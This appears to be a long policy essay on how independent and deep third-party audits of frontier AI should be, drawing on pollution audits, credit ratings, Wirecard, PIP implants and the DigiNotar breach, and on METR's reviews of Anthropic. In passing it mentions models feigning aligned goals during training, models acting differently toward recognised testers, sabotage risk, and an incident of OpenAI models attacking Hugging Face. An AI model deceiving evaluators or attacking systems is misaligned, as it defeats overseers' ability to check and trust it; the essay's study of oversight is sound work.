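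Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one. The main problem was therefore their incentives, not a lack of skill or a few dishonest individuals. In 2015 the regulator added random assignment to its rules.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter compared with hiring more auditors. If 59% of plants exceeded the limit and auditors reported only 7%, they missed or concealed at least 52/59, or 88%, of the violations. If two such auditors each had a veto and their errors were independent, both would still pass a violating plant 78% of the time. If the new system cut that 88% rate by four-fifths, a single auditor would pass a violating plant about 18% of the time. Matching that would take 14 of the old auditors with independent errors, and their errors were unlikely to be independent because they all had the same reason to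 lie.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors tend to please whoever picks and pays them. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers tested them as a package. Other features of the Gujarat system are missing in AI:

- An engineer can measure smoke with an instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no agreed limit for how often a model may deceive people.
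- Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and many auditors. In AI there may be only two or three evaluators with the right skills and no conflicts.
- The regulator could punish plants that broke the limits, so they had a reason to clean up when the reports became honest. A developer under a voluntary accord has less to fear.
- Gujarat's auditors wrote down readings they had good reason to think were false. AI evaluators probably make more honest mistakes, which a change of paymaster would not prevent.

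Repeat checks should carry over best to AI audits. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests on a frozen copy of the model and reread the transcripts. The electricity operator could write this into the contract and hold back part of the evaluator's fee until the second team finished.

### When more auditors make things worse

If developers choose their own auditors, a new auditor can lower the quality of the checks even if nobody else changes anything. For example, an auditor that misses 50% of faults could join a market where the other three miss 10%, 20% and 30%.

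| How a developer gets its approval | Faults missed with three auditors | Faults missed with four |
|---|---|---|
| It hires the most lenient auditor | 30% | 50% |
| Someone else assigns one auditor at random | 20% | 27.5% |
| Every auditor must approve, with independent errors | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The new auditor helps only if all four auditors must approve. Random assignment limits the damage but doesn't remove it, so somebody still has to keep poor auditors out of the pool. The stricter auditors might also loosen their standards to keep their clients.

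Credit ratings are the best-known case. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Two American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, and regulators hoped more competition would improve it. From the mid-1990s, a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial market share, which grew faster in some industries than in others.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave companies higher ratings. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and became worse at predicting which companies would default. An investor who looked only at Moody's and S&P was therefore worse off, even though a third agency had joined them.

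In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed that Fitch was the cause. They argued that industries where Fitch had a larger share also differed in other ways that affected ratings. After accounting for those differences, they found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The case against competition is therefore weaker than the 2011 study alone suggests.

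A bond seller can also ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the best, which is called ratings shopping. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use ratings shopping before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning for AI. They write that a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would go to another.

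The evidence on mortgage bonds broadly fits this. In *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (2016), Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that, below the top rating, bonds with a single rating lost more than bonds with several. A likely reason is that the sellers had left out less favourable opinions. An operator that receives one favourable report should therefore ask whether there were other reports.

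A second auditor's approval provides very little assurance if that auditor bends its standards to avoid losing the client. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied credit ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks sliced up and sold. Top-rated slices with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two agencies. When one agency's method gave a more generous result, the other tended to raise its own rating to match.

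Shopping for auditors can inflate results even when every auditor is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows this with a mathematical model. If honest agencies make random errors and the seller publishes only the best rating, published ratings will be too high on average. Accepting any one auditor's approval lets more faulty agents through for the same reason. The bias grows as the product becomes more complex, because honest opinions then differ more. This is a concern for frontier AI, where experts disagree about how to measure many of the risks.

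The operator can make it harder to shop for a favorable evaluator by requiring the developer to name every evaluator that has started work on the model, including any that didn't finish. A public register of evaluations would be better, provided developers had to enter each one before it began.

### How today's AI evaluators do on these tests

Nearly every outside evaluator of frontier models fails the appointment test, because developers decide whom to let in. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. OpenAI could have picked more lenient assessors, but customers have to trust that it will choose as well next time, when more may be at stake.

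METR does well on payment, because frontier developers give it free credits to use their models but no money. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, but credits as only partly under its control, because the company that provides them can take them away.

METR's personal ties to developers are closer. Curi (2026) reported in a September Axios article, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the top developers. In one case, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work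 at METR.

A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer to the charge that a director's spouse was investigating the company, but it doesn't establish when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the appointment. That date also matters under a rule that counts discussions about a job. Nothing in Curi's report suggests that the marriage affected the findings.

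METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and credits METR for its candour, but argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. METR also hired a senior economist whose previous job was at OpenAI (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025), and who later contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.

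AI research has always been a small and close-knit field, and people who have worked at frontier developers are well placed to test their models. This is the usual defence, but it justifies using such people more than putting them in charge. Under METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the test is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details. Many reasonable people would when the investigator is married to a future director of the company being assessed. METR could avoid the problem by having someone else lead its work on that company.

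Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. It is less clear which way these links would bias an evaluator's findings. Someone who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe might judge a developer more harshly than a neutral observer, or might trust a developer whose leaders share that fear.

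Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't have to please clients, but they can end up dependent on a few donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from June 2026, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The fall may look worse than it was, because charities often record multi-year grants in the year they receive them. Redwood kept working and spent $2.9 million in 2024, partly from savings, but it could not keep that up for many years.

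The article also estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supplied 30–40% of the traceable funding for AI safety research. This figure is doubtful, because the article gives $336 million as the funder's total for AI safety in one place and for all causes in another. But Coefficient Giving has itself said that the field needs more funders. If one donor pays for several evaluators and then stops, they could all close at about the same time, so the operator should check that its main and backup evaluators do not share a principal donor.

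A donor can also have a stake in the result. SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices, gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, according to the article. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times. Neither fact shows whether the funding affects the scores. Coefficient Giving is also linked to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, who is married to Anthropic's president and has worked at the company since January 2025. The article found no evidence that this link had influenced any grants.

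Large consultancies have almost the opposite profile. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would work with Accenture on evaluation. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even a $100 million contract would be about 0.1% of that. But its other services count against its independence. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help other companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

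Neither kind of evaluator passes every test, so the operator could hire one of each. A donor-funded evaluator with social ties to the developer and a consultancy that sells the developer's products would probably have different reasons for staying silent. Both would still need the developer's permission to look inside the model.

### Who would control a common fund

Instead of each developer paying its own evaluators, developers could pay into a common fund that chooses and pays them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10–50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie say is close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would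 run the fund, and evaluators would have to rotate after a set period.

The plan relies on companies joining voluntarily, with the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, providing the initial money. A company that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop paying, which could remove a large share of the fund's income. If six companies contribute, at least one must supply a sixth (16.7%) or more, so the fund would fail an income test with a 15% limit. If three paid $50 million each and three paid $10 million each, each of the larger contributors would supply 28%.

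Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law, like the fees that fund the PCAOB, the board that oversees American auditors. Their example of the limits of voluntary funding is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. If fees were compulsory, a company could not threaten to stop paying, so the size of its share would matter much less.

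Under their proposal, evaluators would bid for each job with a detailed plan, and a committee with fixed terms would choose among the qualified ones by rotation or competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not choose its own evaluator. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These features are similar to those that worked in Gujarat.

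The fund would also have to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to show how paying evaluators for each fault they find can backfire. Suppose a thorough audit costs an evaluator one unit more than a careless one. If developers can tell which evaluators are thorough, they may behave safely when they face one. The thorough evaluator then finds nothing, earns no reward and is one unit worse off than a careless rival, even though it led the developer to behave safely, as society wanted.

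Bova recommends paying every evaluator unless evidence emerges that it missed something it should have caught. In a simple version of this scheme, thorough work pays if the reward multiplied by the chance of exposing a careless audit is greater than the extra cost of being thorough. If that extra cost is one unit, a reward of two units works only if more than half of careless audits are exposed, while a reward of ten units requires exposing only about one in ten. Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure, so the fund could spend less on rewards if it spent more on checking.

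The hardest problem is deciding who controls the fund, since developers would again be choosing their own auditors, this time collectively, and evaluators would be awarding contracts to themselves. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both groups out of its governance and have a publicly accountable body approve its budget, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, does for the PCAOB. That would leave the fund open to political pressure. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, and another left in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new head, each time within months of a change of president.

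A single fund would also become a single point of failure. An evaluator that upset the fund could lose all its income, rather than the tenth it might lose by upsetting one of ten clients. If the fund's committee favoured a particular method, every evaluator that wanted work would adopt it, and they would all miss the same faults. Donors or customers should therefore pay some evaluators instead, and those evaluators should have the same legal right of access as those the fund pays.

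Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but they don't recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers want an accurate picture of the risk because they lose money if they underestimate it, but they may refuse to cover the largest disasters.

Customers could fund testing themselves without waiting for a new law. If 20 electricity networks each put $100,000 into a fund for testing the switching agent, they would have $2 million, with each network supplying only 5%. The networks would want to learn about dangerous faults before their crews encountered them. Those that had already installed the agent might be less keen to learn about faults, so they should not have a majority on the committee that picks the evaluator. The developer would also have to agree to give the evaluator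 access, which 20 customers can demand more effectively than one.

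## How to tell whether an audit goes deep enough

An auditor with no ties to the developer can still be wrong about the switching agent if it sees only what the developer chooses to show. Hiring more auditors helps less if they all rely on the same developer documents, because the developer then becomes the single point of failure. The electricity operator therefore needs to know each auditor's operational depth, which is how much the auditor can check for itself with the access, staff, time and tools it has.

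One audit that looks beyond the developer's documents can catch more serious faults than any number of audits that rely on them, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 30% of an agent's serious faults can't be found from the documents, and an auditor who relies on them misses 20% of the rest. That auditor misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of serious faults. Three such auditors, each with a veto, miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 30.6%, even if their errors on the detectable faults are independent, and adding more auditors can't bring this below 30%. If a single auditor instead investigates beyond the documents and makes four-fifths of the hidden faults detectable, only 6% stay hidden. Still missing 20% of the detectable faults, that auditor misses 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.2 = 24.8% of serious faults.

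### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about ten years. Wirecard said that much of its profit came from partner companies that processed payments in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee controlled the escrow accounts holding the money they owed it. In June 2020, the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of this money, to confirm the balances. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

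Lenders, investors and the rating agency Moody's, which gave Wirecard an investment-grade rating in August 2019, all used accounts that EY had approved. Their judgements of whether the company's cash existed therefore all depended on the same papers, even though they seemed independent.

In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate press allegations about the partner business. KPMG reported the following April that it could not establish whether the partner revenue was genuine, and that it had not received adequate proof of about €1 billion in cash. It did not accept the documents it was given as sufficient, though it did not say it had found a fraud.

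By then Wirecard claimed the money, now €1.9 billion, was in two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the account documents were fake and Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020. A direct reply from OCBC in any earlier year would very probably have shown that the money was not there.

As EY argued, even the most thorough audit may not uncover some frauds in which several parties collude to forge a paper trail, but the Wirecard fraud was exposed once the banks replied directly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public interest entities.

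Asking a bank to confirm a balance works only if the reply comes from the bank. In 2003 the auditors of the Italian dairy group Parmalat received a forged letter on Bank of America letterhead confirming a balance of €3.95 billion. An auditor has to find the bank's address independently and make sure the client doesn't handle the request or the reply.

An AI auditor can look for evidence outside the developer's control. A cloud company has its own record of how much computing power the developer used. Customers know about incidents the developer may have left out of its log. If the developer reports that its agent never energised a power line too early during trials, the auditor could check with the companies that hosted the trials, using contact details it found independently.

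### What TÜV Rheinland did not inspect

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was responsible for checking PIP's design documents and quality system from 1997 to 2010. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

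PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health officials went to the factory in March 2010 after a rise in implant ruptures and discovered the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, said that PIP had deceived it too. That was true, but the deception depended on TÜV Rheinland looking where PIP expected.

A German patient sued, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. In a separate case in 2020, the same court held that a certifier could in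 principle owe patients damages. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

Under the 2017 ruling, certifiers must look more closely only after a warning sign, so a company that hides the warning signs can keep the inspection shallow. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

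For the switching agent, the equivalent of testing an implant is running the model that will operate on the grid, not just reviewing the developer's training procedures. An unannounced test under the operator's own accounts would also help if, as Transluce found, models respond differently to people they recognise.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, mainly of one system. The highest involves continuous checking of the whole company, deep enough to expose deliberate deception.

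| Level | What the auditor can see | Reliance on the company's statements | Can it rule out serious deception? | Judgement in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some confidential information, mainly about one system | Heavy | No | Feasible: the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and risks across the company | Less | No | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
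| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor takes much less for granted | Not completely | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with continuous checking | The conclusion must hold even if the company lies | Yes | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 need technical and organisational advances, and they want the developers closest to the state of the art to take part in early trials.

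A good AAL-2 audit might catch an honest mistake by the developer, but if the grid operator worries that the developer is lying, as Wirecard and PIP did, no audit available in January 2026 could settle the matter. Two AAL-1 audits don't add up to an AAL-2 audit, because both auditors may be taking the same statements on trust.

### A checklist for depth

A level is a useful label, but the operator also needs to know what the auditor did. For each of nine items, the checklist below compares a shallow answer with a deep one.

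| Item | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The auditor sends questions to the public product | It tests the version that will run on the grid, with and without safeguards, and can study its internal workings |
| Internal records | It reads the developer's summary | It picks the raw logs and incident reports it wants |
| Interviews | It meets people whom the developer selects | It can speak privately to whoever did the work |
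| Staff | It sends generalists | It has a counterpart for each role on the developer's team, and a power engineer |
| Computing budget | It can afford a small sample of runs | It can repeat the developer's tests and add its own |
| Time | It has a few days before launch | It has time to follow up surprises |
| Choice of tests | It runs the developer's list | It chooses the tests and does not announce all of them |
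| Publication | The developer can block the report | The developer can remove only narrow categories of secrets, and the auditor can disclose that it did |
| Re-examination | The auditor returns when the contract comes up for renewal | It returns after any important change to the model, its software or its use |

One shallow answer can undo several deep ones, so the answers shouldn't be added up into a score. An auditor with every internal log but only three days to read them won't find much. In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo similarly argues that an auditor given a million documents is as helpless as one given none, and that auditors most need access to people.

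Auditors with deep access can find problems. In October 2026, METR reported that an exercise inside OpenAI had uncovered gaps in the company's monitoring of its AI agents.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. More access can't solve this problem. Cotra would rather outsiders investigate and produce new evidence than check such claims. This gives the grid operator a reason to define the faults it cares about before it hires an auditor. An auditor can test the claim that the agent never energises a line while a crew's lock is on it, but can't test a claim as vague as "the agent is safe".

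### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models several times since 2025, with very different degrees of access. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests, and it interviewed key employees.

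METR asked for more than Anthropic had offered. Near the start, it sent Anthropic a list of assumptions the argument seemed to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It then asked for more detail on some of the answers, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. After Anthropic revised its report, the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR agreed that the risk was low.

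The review still depended heavily on the company. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it could not publish the answers to its list of assumptions. METR had made its own estimates of how long a task the models could complete, but not as part of this review. The review is a careful example of AAL-1, but a developer determined to deceive METR could probably have done so.

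METR (2026) showed the value of outside evidence when it reviewed a later Anthropic report in May. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions badly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating an important field, supported the conclusion.

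An auditor with only Anthropic's report would have had to either reject a correct conclusion or accept a badly supported one. A second auditor with the same report would have faced the same choice.

Two of METR's later publications show how much the depth of an audit can vary even when the same evaluator examines the same developer within weeks. On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight"; they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published sixteen days later, drew on a long investigation at the company to assess how much AI was speeding up its research.

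| Item | Sabotage review, October 2025 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Earlier METR tests, none made for the review | None | No hands-on access to unreleased models |
| Internal records | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data | Anthropic's internal report only | Private report, test scores, training data and staffing figures |
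| Interviews | Calls with important staff | None | About fifteen |
| Time | Several rounds of questions and revisions | "Relatively lightweight" | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff |
| Publication | METR could not publish the answers to its list | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the staffing and interviews for the November assessment. The assessment took 2.5 people eleven weeks, which is about half a year's work for one person. That is generous by the standards of AI evaluation, but it can't provide a counterpart for every role at a company of Anthropic's size.

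The extra depth let METR see information that Anthropic had not published. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Because the public version contained nothing false, auditors who had read only that version would have had no reason to object, however many of them there were.

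METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, relied on the same access. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

That verdict came 16 weeks after the date it referred to. As Brinsa notes, Anthropic's employees may use a model long before the public does, if the public ever gets it, so an auditor who waits for launches will start late. For the grid operator, a verdict on July's model would be of limited use in November if the agent had been running on a newer one since September. The contract should specify which changes trigger a new examination and whether the new version may run before the auditor finishes.

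Anthropic also kept some control over what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that, midway through the audit, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion about that division. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping the check, but an auditor that can't insist on a test doesn't fully control the scope of its audit.

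### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team would get access like an employee's and publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six received company equipment and desks. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological threats, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

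Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Its stated criteria include experience in assessing frontier models and knowledge of how tests can mislead, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's goals during training. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and look for signs that the models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Evaluators inside a company can observe a model during training and follow decisions about its deployment, which outside tests cannot reveal. Anthropic acknowledges that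 there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic is paying Accenture under this arrangement, which fits poorly with Anthropic's own criterion of financial independence. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic concedes the general point and says that pooled or government funding would be better.

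Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, object to the very idea of embedding auditors. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the employees as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". They were responding to a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that proposed giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk teams.

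The objection is serious, but it conflicts with Chiodo's own advice that auditors need access to people above all. An auditor who talks to engineers every day for months will get to know them, even if the auditor works outside the company's offices. It seems better to accept the risk of familiarity and limit it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants permanently but reassigns each one after at most seven years. AI companies change much faster than power plants, so a limit of a year or two might suit them better. An evaluator could also have someone who has never worked at the company review the findings and sign the report.

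Chiodo and Edwards also dislike Anthropic's right to redact, which Amodei's essay reserved for material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo said that a company that starts from there has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expected political and commercial considerations to decide what Anthropic cut. Anthropic says it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, likewise reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions.

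METR's November assessment, most of which it did before the new arrangement began, gives some support to both sides. Anthropic let unwelcome conclusions stand, including the one about the early-warning threshold, and METR was free to say that redactions had removed most of its best evidence. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the material was commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere, but Edwards was right that commercial interests would play a part.

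Redactions were not always so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers, and METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject as much as the terms, since the speed of a company's research is closely related to its most valuable secrets.

When readers can't see the evidence, they have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's. This is better because METR has less reason to flatter Anthropic, but it makes METR a single point of failure. Cotra points out that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators too, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

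A second evaluator could see the unredacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. It would need to work from the original records, since rereading METR's draft would add little. Sharing Anthropic's secrets with another organisation would increase the risk of leaks. For the switching agent, the operator could reduce that risk by giving the second evaluator only the evidence the approval depends on, such as the raw transcripts of the switching tests.

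## How many parties must vouch for a website's certificate

Browser makers and the companies that vouch for websites have rules that set exact numbers for how many parties must vouch for a site, while the electricity operator has no rule for how many evaluators an approval needs. Many of the website rules address weaknesses that became obvious in 2011, when an intruder broke into one small Dutch company and became able to impersonate some of the best-known sites on the internet.

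### Who vouches for a website

When you type your bank's address into a browser, the request crosses networks that neither you nor the bank controls. A computer along the way could pretend to be the bank. To guard against this, the bank's computer presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. The browser then checks that the computer holds the matching secret key.

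An organisation called a certificate authority signs the statement after checking that the applicant controls the address. The check is usually automatic. The authority gives the applicant a random number to publish on the site or in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and issues the certificate if it finds the number there. This check doesn't establish whether the applicant is honest, so a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a site they own.

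To decide whose signatures to accept, a browser uses a root list of authorities whose keys it trusts without further proof. These keys are its trust anchors. An authority on the list can authorise others, so the browser follows the signatures back until it reaches a key on the list.

The system was weak because any of these authorities could vouch for any site. Buying a certificate from the most careful authority did not make a bank safer, because browsers would also accept a certificate for the bank's address from the least careful one. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said that a browser trusted about 600 authorities in 2011 and called each a single point of failure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had only 54 on its root list, so ENISA's figure probably includes authorities that other authorities had authorised.

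If any one authority's approval is enough, an attacker needs to break into only one of them. Suppose each authority has a 0.1% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others. With 60 authorities, the chance of at least one break-in is about 6% a year, and with 600 it is about 45%. Customers benefit from having many authorities to choose from, especially if one closes, but under this rule each new authority makes every website slightly less safe.

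### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for ordinary websites and for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs what happened.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
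| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that issues certificates |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar repairs a routine check that had stopped working, finds false certificates and starts to revoke them |
| 4 August | Large-scale use of a false Google certificate begins in Iran |
| 28 August | An Iranian Gmail user posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
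| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government publicly withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar kept the servers that issued certificates in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan and a PIN, and two people had to approve each ordinary request. But *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, found strong signs that staff could reach these servers over the office's management network. One weak password gave access to all of them, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software.

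The intruder took over all eight servers. The two-person rule did not help because it applied only to staff, and the software signed requests automatically whenever the relevant key was active. An employee had to activate each key with a smartcard, but server logs indicate that DigiNotar had left some keys active. The smartcard for the keys used for payment terminals in shops had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

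Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including some for Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. The list may be incomplete, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers the intruder had breached, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. For the same reason, nobody could be sure which of DigiNotar's other certificates were genuine.

Someone used one of the false certificates to send Iranian users to fake versions of Google's sites, where the attacker could capture passwords and probably read email. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since people can share an address or use more than one.

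Many browsers ask the authority's server whether a certificate is still valid before they accept it. This revocation check should have limited the damage, but DigiNotar's server answered "good" for the false Google certificate about 654,000 times. DigiNotar had no record of the certificate, and its server followed the standard practice of approving any serial number it had not revoked. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to reject every certificate missing from a list of known valid ones.

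The attack was discovered partly by luck. Google had built an extra check into its Chrome browser for certificates on Google's own sites, so Chrome warned the Gmail user. If the attacker had chosen a site without this protection, the attack could have gone on longer.

### What the auditors had approved

DigiNotar had passed its audits. According to ENISA, an independent auditor examined it every year against a European standard for certificate authorities, and DigiNotar's website displayed a statement that its management system complied.

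Several public bodies oversaw DigiNotar, but they all relied on the same auditor. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a report by the Dutch government's internal audit service, found that none of them paid much attention to how deep the audits went. Some audits of certificate authorities mainly covered management procedures, while others also examined the technology. The auditor did a full examination only every three years, with partial ones in between, and never came unannounced. Audits of the breast-implant maker PIP were similar. The last DigiNotar report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, usually asked for the report around August and had not yet asked for it.

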